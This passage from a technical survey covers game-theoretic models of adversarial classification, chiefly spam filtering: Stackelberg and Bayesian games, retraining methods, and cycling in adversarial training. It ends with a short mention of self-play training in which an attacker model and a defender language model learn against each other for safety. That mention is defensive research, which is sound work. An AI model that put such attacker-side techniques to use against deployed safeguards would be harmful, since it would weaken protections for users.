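where ℓ′_A is the slope of the adversary's loss and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Each email moves along the weight vector, because a change at right angles to it would cost the adversary something without affecting the score. The number τᵢ says how far the email moves, and its score changes by τᵢ · ‖w‖². The email provider's collection has 541,713 features, so the theorem replaces 541,713 unknowns per email with one.

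The learner can now treat the equations for τᵢ as ordinary constraints and use standard solvers. The problem is still not convex in general, so a solver may stop at a filter that is only locally optimal. The theorem guarantees a Stackelberg equilibrium only for a global optimum.

### A worked example

Suppose the adversary's loss is the email's score and every email has weight 1/n. The slope of the loss is then 1, so τᵢ = −1/ρ_A for every email. If ‖w‖² is 4 and ρ_A is 8, every score falls by 4/8 = 0.5.

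An ordinary SVM is trained to score spam at least 1 and legitimate mail at most −1, with a penalty for emails that miss these targets. In the Stackelberg game, the learner aims to meet the same targets after the adversary responds. If the response lowers scores by 0.5, the filter must be trained to score the original spam at least 1.5 and the original legitimate mail at most −0.5. The result is an SVM with uneven margins, a method that already existed for sorting documents. As ρ_A grows, the reduction in scores shrinks towards zero and the filter approaches an ordinary SVM.

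A Stackelberg learner expects a greater loss from large weights than a learner at a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game does. Using the same numbers, suppose each learner considers doubling all its weights. In the simultaneous game, the learner takes the altered emails as fixed. Doubling the weights would double the 0.5 points that the adversary removed from each email's score, so the learner expects to lose 1 point per email. The Stackelberg learner knows that the adversary will respond to the new weights by moving each email twice as far, so it expects to lose 16/8 = 2 points per email.

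A linear loss gives the adversary the same reason to lower every email's score, even if the email would get through anyway. The logistic loss is more realistic because its slope is close to zero for low scores. With the same ‖w‖² and ρ_A, an email that scores 3 drops by about 0.46, while one that scores −3 drops by about 0.02. In Brückner and Scheffer's simulations with ρ_A at 4, the logistic adversary added an average of 14.6 words to each spam email and 1.4 to each legitimate one.

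### Did the order of moves matter?

Brückner and Scheffer tested three Stackelberg filters on the same four email collections they later used for the Nash filters. All three used the logistic loss for the learner, so the linear version was not exactly the SVM from the example. The adversary's loss was logistic in one filter, linear in another, and worst-case in the third, where the adversary wants only to increase the learner's loss. The table counts significant wins and losses over 80 periods, as in the tests of the Nash filters.

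| Filter | Against ordinary SVM | Against logistic regression | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic | 69 won, 6 lost | 57 won, 5 lost | 16 won, 14 lost |
| Stackelberg, linear | 54 won, 6 lost | 48 won, 6 lost | 17 won, 33 lost |
| Stackelberg, worst-case | 50 won, 8 lost | 29 won, 0 lost | 2 won, 57 lost |

The logistic Stackelberg filter is the closest counterpart to the Nash filter, and the two performed about equally well, with no significant difference in 50 of the 80 periods. The linear Stackelberg filter lost to the Nash filter about twice as often as it won, so the adversary's loss function seems to have mattered more than the order of moves. However, the linear filter was the fastest of the game-based filters to train.

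The test could not measure the full benefit of committing first, because the emails were written before the filters existed and no spammer had probed those filters. Anticipating the adversary helps the learner most when the adversary responds to the learner's own filter, and measuring that benefit would require a live test or a simulated adversary.

### Games in which the adversary leads

*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) reverses the order. The adversary first chooses how to transform the bad items, anticipating the learner's response. The learner then fits the best classifier to the transformed data. The paper uses this game to predict how well a type of classifier will work in the long run and which features are worth the effort of obtaining. For example, maintaining a blacklist of internet addresses takes effort,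 which is wasted if spammers can easily evade the list.

In one simulation, a single feature averages 5 for good items and 1 for bad ones, and the best classifier misclassifies 0.22% of all items before the adversary changes anything. The adversary can multiply the feature by the same constant for every bad item. Each bad item that gets through earns 1, minus a penalty for each unit of change. With no penalty, even the best classifier misses a significant share of the bad items. At a penalty of 0.2 per unit, the adversary's gain is close to zero, since moving a typical bad item from 1 to 5 would take away 0.8 of the 1 it earns. At a penalty of 0.7, the adversary hardly changes anything and the error rate is close to 0.22% again.

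*A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, a shorter and earlier paper by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, used six features. When both kinds of error cost the learner the same, free changes raised the adversary's average profit per bad item from 0.19 to 0.50, while a penalty of 0.2 held it to 0.20. When blocking a good item cost the learner ten times as much as passing a bad one, the learner let most items through, and the adversary earned 0.61 without changing anything and 0.98 with free changes.

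Brückner and Scheffer objected that an adversary who leads has to reveal how the data will change before the learner commits to a model. This contradicts the usual idea of an adversary and leaves the learner with an ordinary learning problem on the altered data. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had already offered an answer. Their game begins after the learner has chosen its features and installed a first classifier, which the adversary knows exists. The adversary then changes the data, and the learner notices and retunes the classifier. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues accepted that the learner's problem is ordinary once the transformation is known, but the game is meant to predict which transformation the adversary will choose.

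The two orders therefore suit different decisions, and who leads depends partly on how quickly each side can update. A provider that cannot quickly replace its filter needs to know, before installing it, how spammers will respond. A provider that can retrain after every attack may care more about which features will still be useful afterwards.

### Solving larger games

Brückner and Scheffer's theorem does not cover features that record only whether a word is present. Li and Vorobeychik used such features in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* and found optimal classifiers with mixed-integer linear programming, a method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) reported in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* that an exact algorithm of this type could handle only 10 to 30 features.

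An alternative, RAD, works with any learning algorithm. It trains a classifier, computes the adversary's best response for each malicious training example, adds the altered examples to the training data and retrains. It repeats this until the adversary's responses produce no new examples, which took 5 to 20 rounds in the experiments.

At that point, the training data already contain the adversary's best response to the final classifier. The training loss includes the losses on those responses, the original malicious examples and all the earlier disguises, so it is at least as large as the classifier's loss in the Stackelberg game. That loss is in turn at least as large as the leader's optimal loss. Retraining therefore minimises an upper bound on the leader's optimal loss. The bound may be loose, because the classifier is also trained on disguises that the adversary would no longer use.

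On Enron emails with 30 yes-or-no features, RAD did nearly as well as the exact method and took much less time. Its guarantee depends on computing the adversary's responses correctly, which is NP-hard in many models. If real attackers find better disguises than the simulated ones, the guarantee no longer holds. Li and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for a version that searches from several random starting points, which allows for the search missing the adversary's best response at a certain rate.

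If both players use squared loss, an exact solution is possible even for large problems. The adversary wants email i to receive a particular score zᵢ and pays γ times the squared distance it moves the email. With α = ‖w‖²/γ, the score after the adversary's best response is

(w·xᵢ + α · zᵢ) / (1 + α)

This is a weighted average of the original score and the adversary's target. If ‖w‖² is 4 and γ is 8, α is 0.5. An email with an original score of 3 and a target of 0 then gets a score of 2.

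In 2020, Bishop and co-authors found the first method for solving this game exactly. It narrowed down the learner's lowest possible loss step by step, and each step required solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that takes a lot of computation. When Wang, Chen and colleagues ran this method for *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021), it needed about 30 such programs per game. They showed that one is enough, then simplified that program to a smaller and easier kind of convex problem. The final version was up to 20,000 times faster than the 2020 method.

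A reformulation from 2022 avoids these programs altogether. It replaces w and α with

u = 2w / (√γ · (1 + α)) and v = (α − 1) / (α + 1)

The variables u and v always satisfy ‖u‖² + v² = 1, and the final score is a linear function of them. The learner's problem becomes ordinary least squares with the solution restricted to a sphere of radius 1. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves it by keeping two copies of the variables. One copy fits the data, the other stays on the sphere, and the algorithm gradually brings the two together. Each round solves a linear system with the same matrix, so most of the computation is done only once. The method was as accurate as earlier solvers and faster, especially on data with many features and mostly zero values.

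However, squared loss doesn't model a spammer well, because it gives the adversary a reason to raise the score of an email that is already below the target. A real spammer would accept any score that gets the email through. Squared loss fits better when the adversary wants a numerical prediction to reach a particular value.

An adversary may also have several best responses that are equally good for it but harm the learner to different degrees. In a pessimistic bilevel model, the learner prepares for the most harmful of them. Brückner and Scheffer included this precaution in their definition of the equilibrium, but it was unnecessary under their theorem, which guaranteed a unique best response in terms of the features. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) applies the pessimistic approach to classification.

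### Followers who are not attackers

The follower in a Stackelberg game can also be an ordinary person, such as a loan applicant, who may change their own data in response to a classifier. "Strategic Classification" (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, studies this case.

The follower can also be part of the training procedure. Adversarial regularisation trains a language model on slightly altered inputs so that small changes affect its output less. Developers usually treat this as a zero-sum game and update the model and the alterations in turn. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) objects that this approach treats the two players equally, although only the model's performance matters. In its method, SALT, the model leads and a follower generates the alterations.

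SALT calculates several of the follower's update steps and accounts for how a change in the model would affect them. The same anticipation of the follower's response leads a Stackelberg learner to avoid large weights, but SALT approximates that response instead of solving for it exactly. It outperformed earlier forms of adversarial regularisation on machine translation and language understanding tasks. The developer designs the follower and so knows its aims and costs, whereas a mail provider can only estimate a spammer's.

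## 2013 to 2026: unknown adversaries and repeated play

The prediction games of Brückner and colleagues require a value for how reluctant the adversary is to change its emails, which the researchers tried and failed to estimate from past mail. Each player also moves only once, although a defence that stops today's attack may fail against an attack designed to get around it.

### A prior over the adversary's costs

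Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, replaced the single figure with a probability distribution. In their game, the model predicts a number instead of a class. The adversary wants the prediction for item i to be close to a target zᵢ, and it pays for changing the data. With quadratic costs, it minimises

Σᵢ dᵢ · (w·x′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

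The weight dᵢ measures how much the adversary cares about prediction i relative to the penalty for changing the data. The adversary knows these weights, but the learner has only a prior, a probability distribution over their possible values. This makes it a Bayesian game, in which a player has such a distribution over unknown facts about the other.

The adversary's strategy specifies the altered data for every possible set of weights. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the learner's model minimizes expected cost given this strategy and the prior, and the strategy gives the adversary's best response to that model for every set of weights. If the prior puts all its probability on one set of weights, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

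For example, suppose there is one spam email with a single feature, whose value is 1. The model multiplies the feature by w. The learner wants to predict 1, and its cost is the squared error plus 0.17·w². The adversary wants the prediction to be 0. Changes are cheap for one possible adversary (d = 1) and expensive for another (d = 1/9), and the learner considers both equally likely. The adversary's best response lowers the feature to

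x′ = 1 / (1 + d·w²)

If w is 1, the first adversary lowers the feature to 0.5 and the second lowers it to 0.9. The learner's best weight against these two values is their mean divided by the sum of their mean square and 0.17, which is 0.7 / (0.53 + 0.17) = 1, so these actions form a Bayesian equilibrium. The table compares other beliefs the learner might have used to choose its weight, while the adversaries keep to their equilibrium responses.

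| Learner's belief | Weight chosen | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Either adversary, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| Only the adversary with expensive changes | 0.91 | 0.306 |
| One average adversary (d = 5/9) | 1.15 | 0.315 |
| No adversary | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| Only the adversary with cheap changes | 1.21 | 0.332 |

A learner who plans for the average adversary expects the feature to fall to about 0.58, but the feature actually averages 0.7. The learner therefore chooses too large a weight and, in this example, does no better than one who ignores the adversary.

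### Other cost functions

Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which the Bayesian equilibrium is unique, but only for quadratic costs. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extended the result to other smooth, convex costs. These include logistic loss, which suits spam filtering better than squared loss.

Their condition is strict monotonicity of the slopes of the players' costs. This means that for any two different pairs of strategies, the change in each slope times the change in the corresponding action, summed over the players and averaged over the prior, is positive. If the condition holds and the players choose from suitably bounded sets, exactly one equilibrium exists. Roughly, each player's own action must affect its slope more than the other player's action does. The uniqueness condition for the Nash game serves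 the same purpose.

Computing the equilibrium is difficult because the adversary's strategy must specify a response for every possible set of weights. When the prior contains only K sets of weights, Guo and colleagues draw one at random at each step, then adjust the learner's model and that adversary's response, each in the direction that lowers its own loss. The computation per step does not grow with K. Under a stronger version of the condition, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. For general priors, they give a gradient method that also converges to the equilibrium, but each step requires averaging over the whole prior.

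For an adversary with quadratic costs, they substitute the formula for its best response into the learner's expected cost and minimise the result by stochastic gradient descent. They call the solution a Bayesian equilibrium, but their definition of equilibrium keeps the adversary's rule fixed while the learner chooses. The calculation instead lets the learner anticipate how the adversary will respond to each model, as a Stackelberg leader would. In the example above, it gives a weight of about 0.80 instead of 1.

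Großhans and colleagues had compared their Bayesian strategy with a Nash strategy, a worst-case strategy and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues used a similar set-up with Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. They trained on 500 emails, tested on another 500 and averaged over ten random splits. Their Nash strategy assumed an adversary with the prior's average weights, and their fourth method was ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights.

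The new method had the lowest prediction error under all three kinds of prior tested. The Nash strategy and ridge regression did fairly well when the prior's variance was small but poorly when it was large. The test favours the Bayesian methods because the simulated adversary's weights came from the same prior that the learner used. The new method's advantage over the 2013 algorithm may come partly from letting the learner lead.

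Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, applied the Bayesian approach to classification when the learner does not know the attacker's payoff. The number of possible attacks grows exponentially with the number of features, but their formula for the equilibrium classifiers keeps the calculation manageable. They illustrated it with a game based on real credit card data.

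When a learner commits first against an adversary of unknown type, the game is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Finding the leader's best strategy in such a game is NP-hard, as Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) note in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*. They describe a 2008 method that solves these games by mixed-integer programming, as well as their own two-level model. In their model, a set of ordinary Stackelberg games handles the attacks, and a Bayesian Stackelberg game above them handles the uncertainty about the adversary's type.

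### Simulating the adversary's decision

The Bayesian game with simultaneous moves still assumes that the players share a lot of knowledge. The adversary has to predict the learner's model to play its equilibrium strategy, and that model depends on the learner's prior. A spammer would therefore need to know what the mail provider believes about spammers. A Bayesian Stackelberg game reduces this problem because the adversary sees the model and does not need to know the prior.

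Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, considered it unrealistic in security to assume that players share knowledge of costs and beliefs. They named Großhans and colleagues' game as the only earlier attempt to relax this assumption. Adversarial risk analysis is a way to advise only one player, who treats the opponent's decision as random and uses their own beliefs to forecast it. The opponent does not have to know those beliefs, and the two players do not have to reach an equilibrium.

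The filter of Naveiro and colleagues uses the same sum as the 2004 filter, over every spam email x that a spammer could have turned into the incoming email x′:

Σₓ P(spammer turns x into x′) · P(x | spam)

In the 2004 game, the probability that the spammer turns email x into x′ is always 0 or 1 because the game assumes complete information. Naveiro and colleagues estimate this probability by simulation. They draw random values for the spammer's gain from an email that gets through, its loss from a blocked one, the cost of each change, its risk tolerance and its estimate of the chance of being blocked, then work out the best attack for those values. They repeat this 1,000 times. If 300 of the simulated spammers would turn x into x′, the estimated probability is 0.3. An undisguised spam email therefore no longer gets probability zero merely because one particular spammer would have disguised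 it.

The spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked is the hardest value to model. It depends on what the spammer thinks the filter's owner believes about spammers, which depends on what the owner thinks the spammer believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop after the first step. They model the estimate as a distribution centred on the owner's probability that the altered email is spam, with a wider spread when the owner is less sure.

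They trained the filter on three quarters of the Spambase emails and tested it against a simulated spammer who could add one word. They also ran a two-word version on Spambase and two other collections. The table gives average results under attack over 100 repetitions.

| Emails and attack | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, new filter | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
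| Spambase, one word | 0.761 | 0.919 | 50.0% | 17.7% |
| Spambase, two words | 0.724 | 0.904 | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron, two words | 0.534 | 0.824 | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam, two words | 0.800 | 0.958 | 100% | 5.7% |

In the one-word test, the new filter blocked 1.9% of legitimate emails. The published figure for naive Bayes is 68%, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 6.8%, because a filter that blocked 68% could not have reached an accuracy of 0.761.

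*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) reports that naive Bayes has an accuracy of 0.886 on Spambase without an attack. The new filter did better than this even under attack. Much of the gain comes from legitimate emails that resemble undisguised spam. The new filter lets these emails through for the same reason the 2004 filter did.

In these tests, the spammer's gain and costs matched the averages that the learner assumed. Naveiro and colleagues therefore ran a further test in which the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked differed from the assumed value. They compared their new filter with a game-theoretic one that treated the assumed value as certain. When the spammer behaved almost as assumed, the two did about equally well, and the new filter lost accuracy if it allowed for too much uncertainty. When the spammer deviated further, the game-theoretic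 filter got worse, while the new filter's accuracy stayed above 0.87 in every variant. This shows that the new filter is robust to one wrong belief about the spammer, but they did not vary the spammer's gain and costs in the same way.

The method requires a lot of computation because the filter runs a simulation for every possible original of every email it receives. With n words and no limits on the attack, there can be 2^n originals. Limiting the spammer to k added words reduces the number to the order of n^k. Naveiro and colleagues also sampled only some of the originals. With half of them, accuracy in the one-word test fell from 0.919 to 0.905, and the median email took half as long to classify. With a tenth of them, accuracy fell to 0.841. For applications where this is still too slow, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) proposes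 accounting for the adversary during training instead of at each classification.

The learner also has to choose distributions for the adversary's gains, costs and attitude to risk, and may have little data to base them on. Naveiro and colleagues suggested that a learner who plays the game repeatedly could update these distributions after each round. Game theory nevertheless remained the field's prevailing approach in 2026, according to the conference abstract *Advances in Bayesian Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

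### Best responses that never settle

In a repeated one-shot game, players treat each round of the same game as if it were the only one. With alternating best responses, each player responds to the other's latest action. A player who looks ahead also considers how an action will affect the opponent's later ones. *Playing to Learn Better* (2020) adapts Großhans and colleagues' game to repeated interaction, where the learner chooses among several classifiers and adversaries differ in strength.

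Alternating best responses made the 2004 spam game oscillate. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved that this can happen even in a simple zero-sum game that has an equilibrium. They studied adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly attacks a model and retrains it on the altered data. The classifier is linear, and the adversary can shift each feature by up to ε.

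Suppose a feature averages 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, and ε is 0.5. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts the averages to −0.3 and 0.3. The retrained classifier then gives it a negative weight. The adversary responds by shifting the original averages the other way, to 0.7 and −0.7, and the next classifier makes the weight positive again.

Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its average is within ε of zero. They proved that a nonzero weight on such a feature either becomes zero or changes sign in the next round. They also proved that if the data contain enough non-robust features that are each weakly predictive of the class, ε is more than twice the average of each of these features, and the penalty on large weights is high enough, the classifier keeps relying on them and training never converges.

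At the Nash equilibrium, the classifier ignores non-robust features. In the example, the adversary shifts the feature by only 0.2, which makes its average zero in both classes, so using the feature does not help the learner. Because the learner gives the feature zero weight, the adversary gains nothing by changing the shift. Alternating play does not reach this equilibrium because the adversary always shifts the feature by the full 0.5.

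The equilibrium classifier is unique. The learner can also avoid the cycle by including the formula for the worst attack in its training objective, so that it anticipates the attack instead of reacting to the last one. Balcan and colleagues proved that this also produces a classifier that ignores the non-robust features. In their experiments, standard adversarial training failed to converge, as their theory predicted. The theorem assumes that the attacker and the learner each make an exact best response. Neural network training only approximates these responses, so the theorem does not show that it always cycles.

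### The slower player leads

Alternating best responses assume that the players take turns, but a provider may retrain its filter many times before spammers change their emails. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, showed that how often each side adapts relative to the other determines who leads. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best response to it, and the provider is the Stackelberg leader. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, the spammers lead. The filter in place when they change their emails hardly matters to them, because most of those emails will face a retrained one.

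In Zrnic and colleagues' model, the faster player updates several times after each move by the slower player. The faster player can therefore come close to its best response, and the slower player can choose its action with that response in mind. They proved that under suitable conditions, play converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the slower player. These include a large enough difference in speed and the use of a no-regret method by the people being classified. Over many rounds, the average loss of such a method approaches that of the best single action the player could have repeated throughout. The learner does not need to know the other side's costs, but it must be able to tell how quickly the other side adapts.

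Zrnic and colleagues proved that if the learner uses logistic regression and people change their features to get higher scores without changing their true labels, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the people lead. The learner therefore does better by following, which gives a provider a reason to retrain quickly. The result does not cover every kind of adversary, and with general losses, either player may prefer either role.

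Some people already act as leaders when they face algorithms that update quickly. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together to make the platform raise fares, then log back on once it does.

### Players who look ahead

A player who looks ahead can take advantage of a learner that adapts automatically. A 2019 result showed that the opponent of a no-regret learner can get at least about as much per round as a Stackelberg leader would by repeating one fixed strategy. The learner's average payoff must approach that of a best response to the repeated strategy, so the opponent can lead without announcing anything or knowing which algorithm the learner uses. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the same guarantee for Bayesian games and studies which learning algorithms stop an opponent from getting even more by varying its strategy.

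In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the learner leads by committing to a learning algorithm for the whole repeated game. For example, a mail provider would choose a rule for retraining its filter instead of a single filter. The opponent's payoffs come from a known prior, and the learner looks for the algorithm with the best expected result after the opponent responds. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium of the entire repeated game, so the learner accounts for how today's retraining affects later attacks.

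A learner without a reliable prior can try to learn about its opponents during play. Roussillon and Loiseau's learner updates its classifier after each round of feedback. Its regret, the gap between its total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, stays small and does not depend on the number of possible attacks.

*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader who faces several followers of unknown types over many rounds. It divides the leader's strategies into regions within which the followers' best responses stay the same. The leader's problem is linear within each region, so the leader can use the results of past rounds to find a good strategy. The method assumes the followers' types are random. Spammers might not fit this assumption, since a successful filter may drive some of them away and leave the more capable ones. The paper includes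 an unproved conjecture that the approach also works when an adversary chooses the types.

In self-play training, a model learns against an opponent that is also learning, or plays both roles itself. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) cites an example for language models, *Chasing moving targets with online self-play reinforcement learning for safer language models*. Unlike a fixed set of attacks, training both sides exposes the defender to attacks that change as it improves. But if each side mainly reacts to the other's latest version, training may cycle, as it does in Balcan and colleagues' game, and a defender that beats the current attacker may no longer beat an earlier one.
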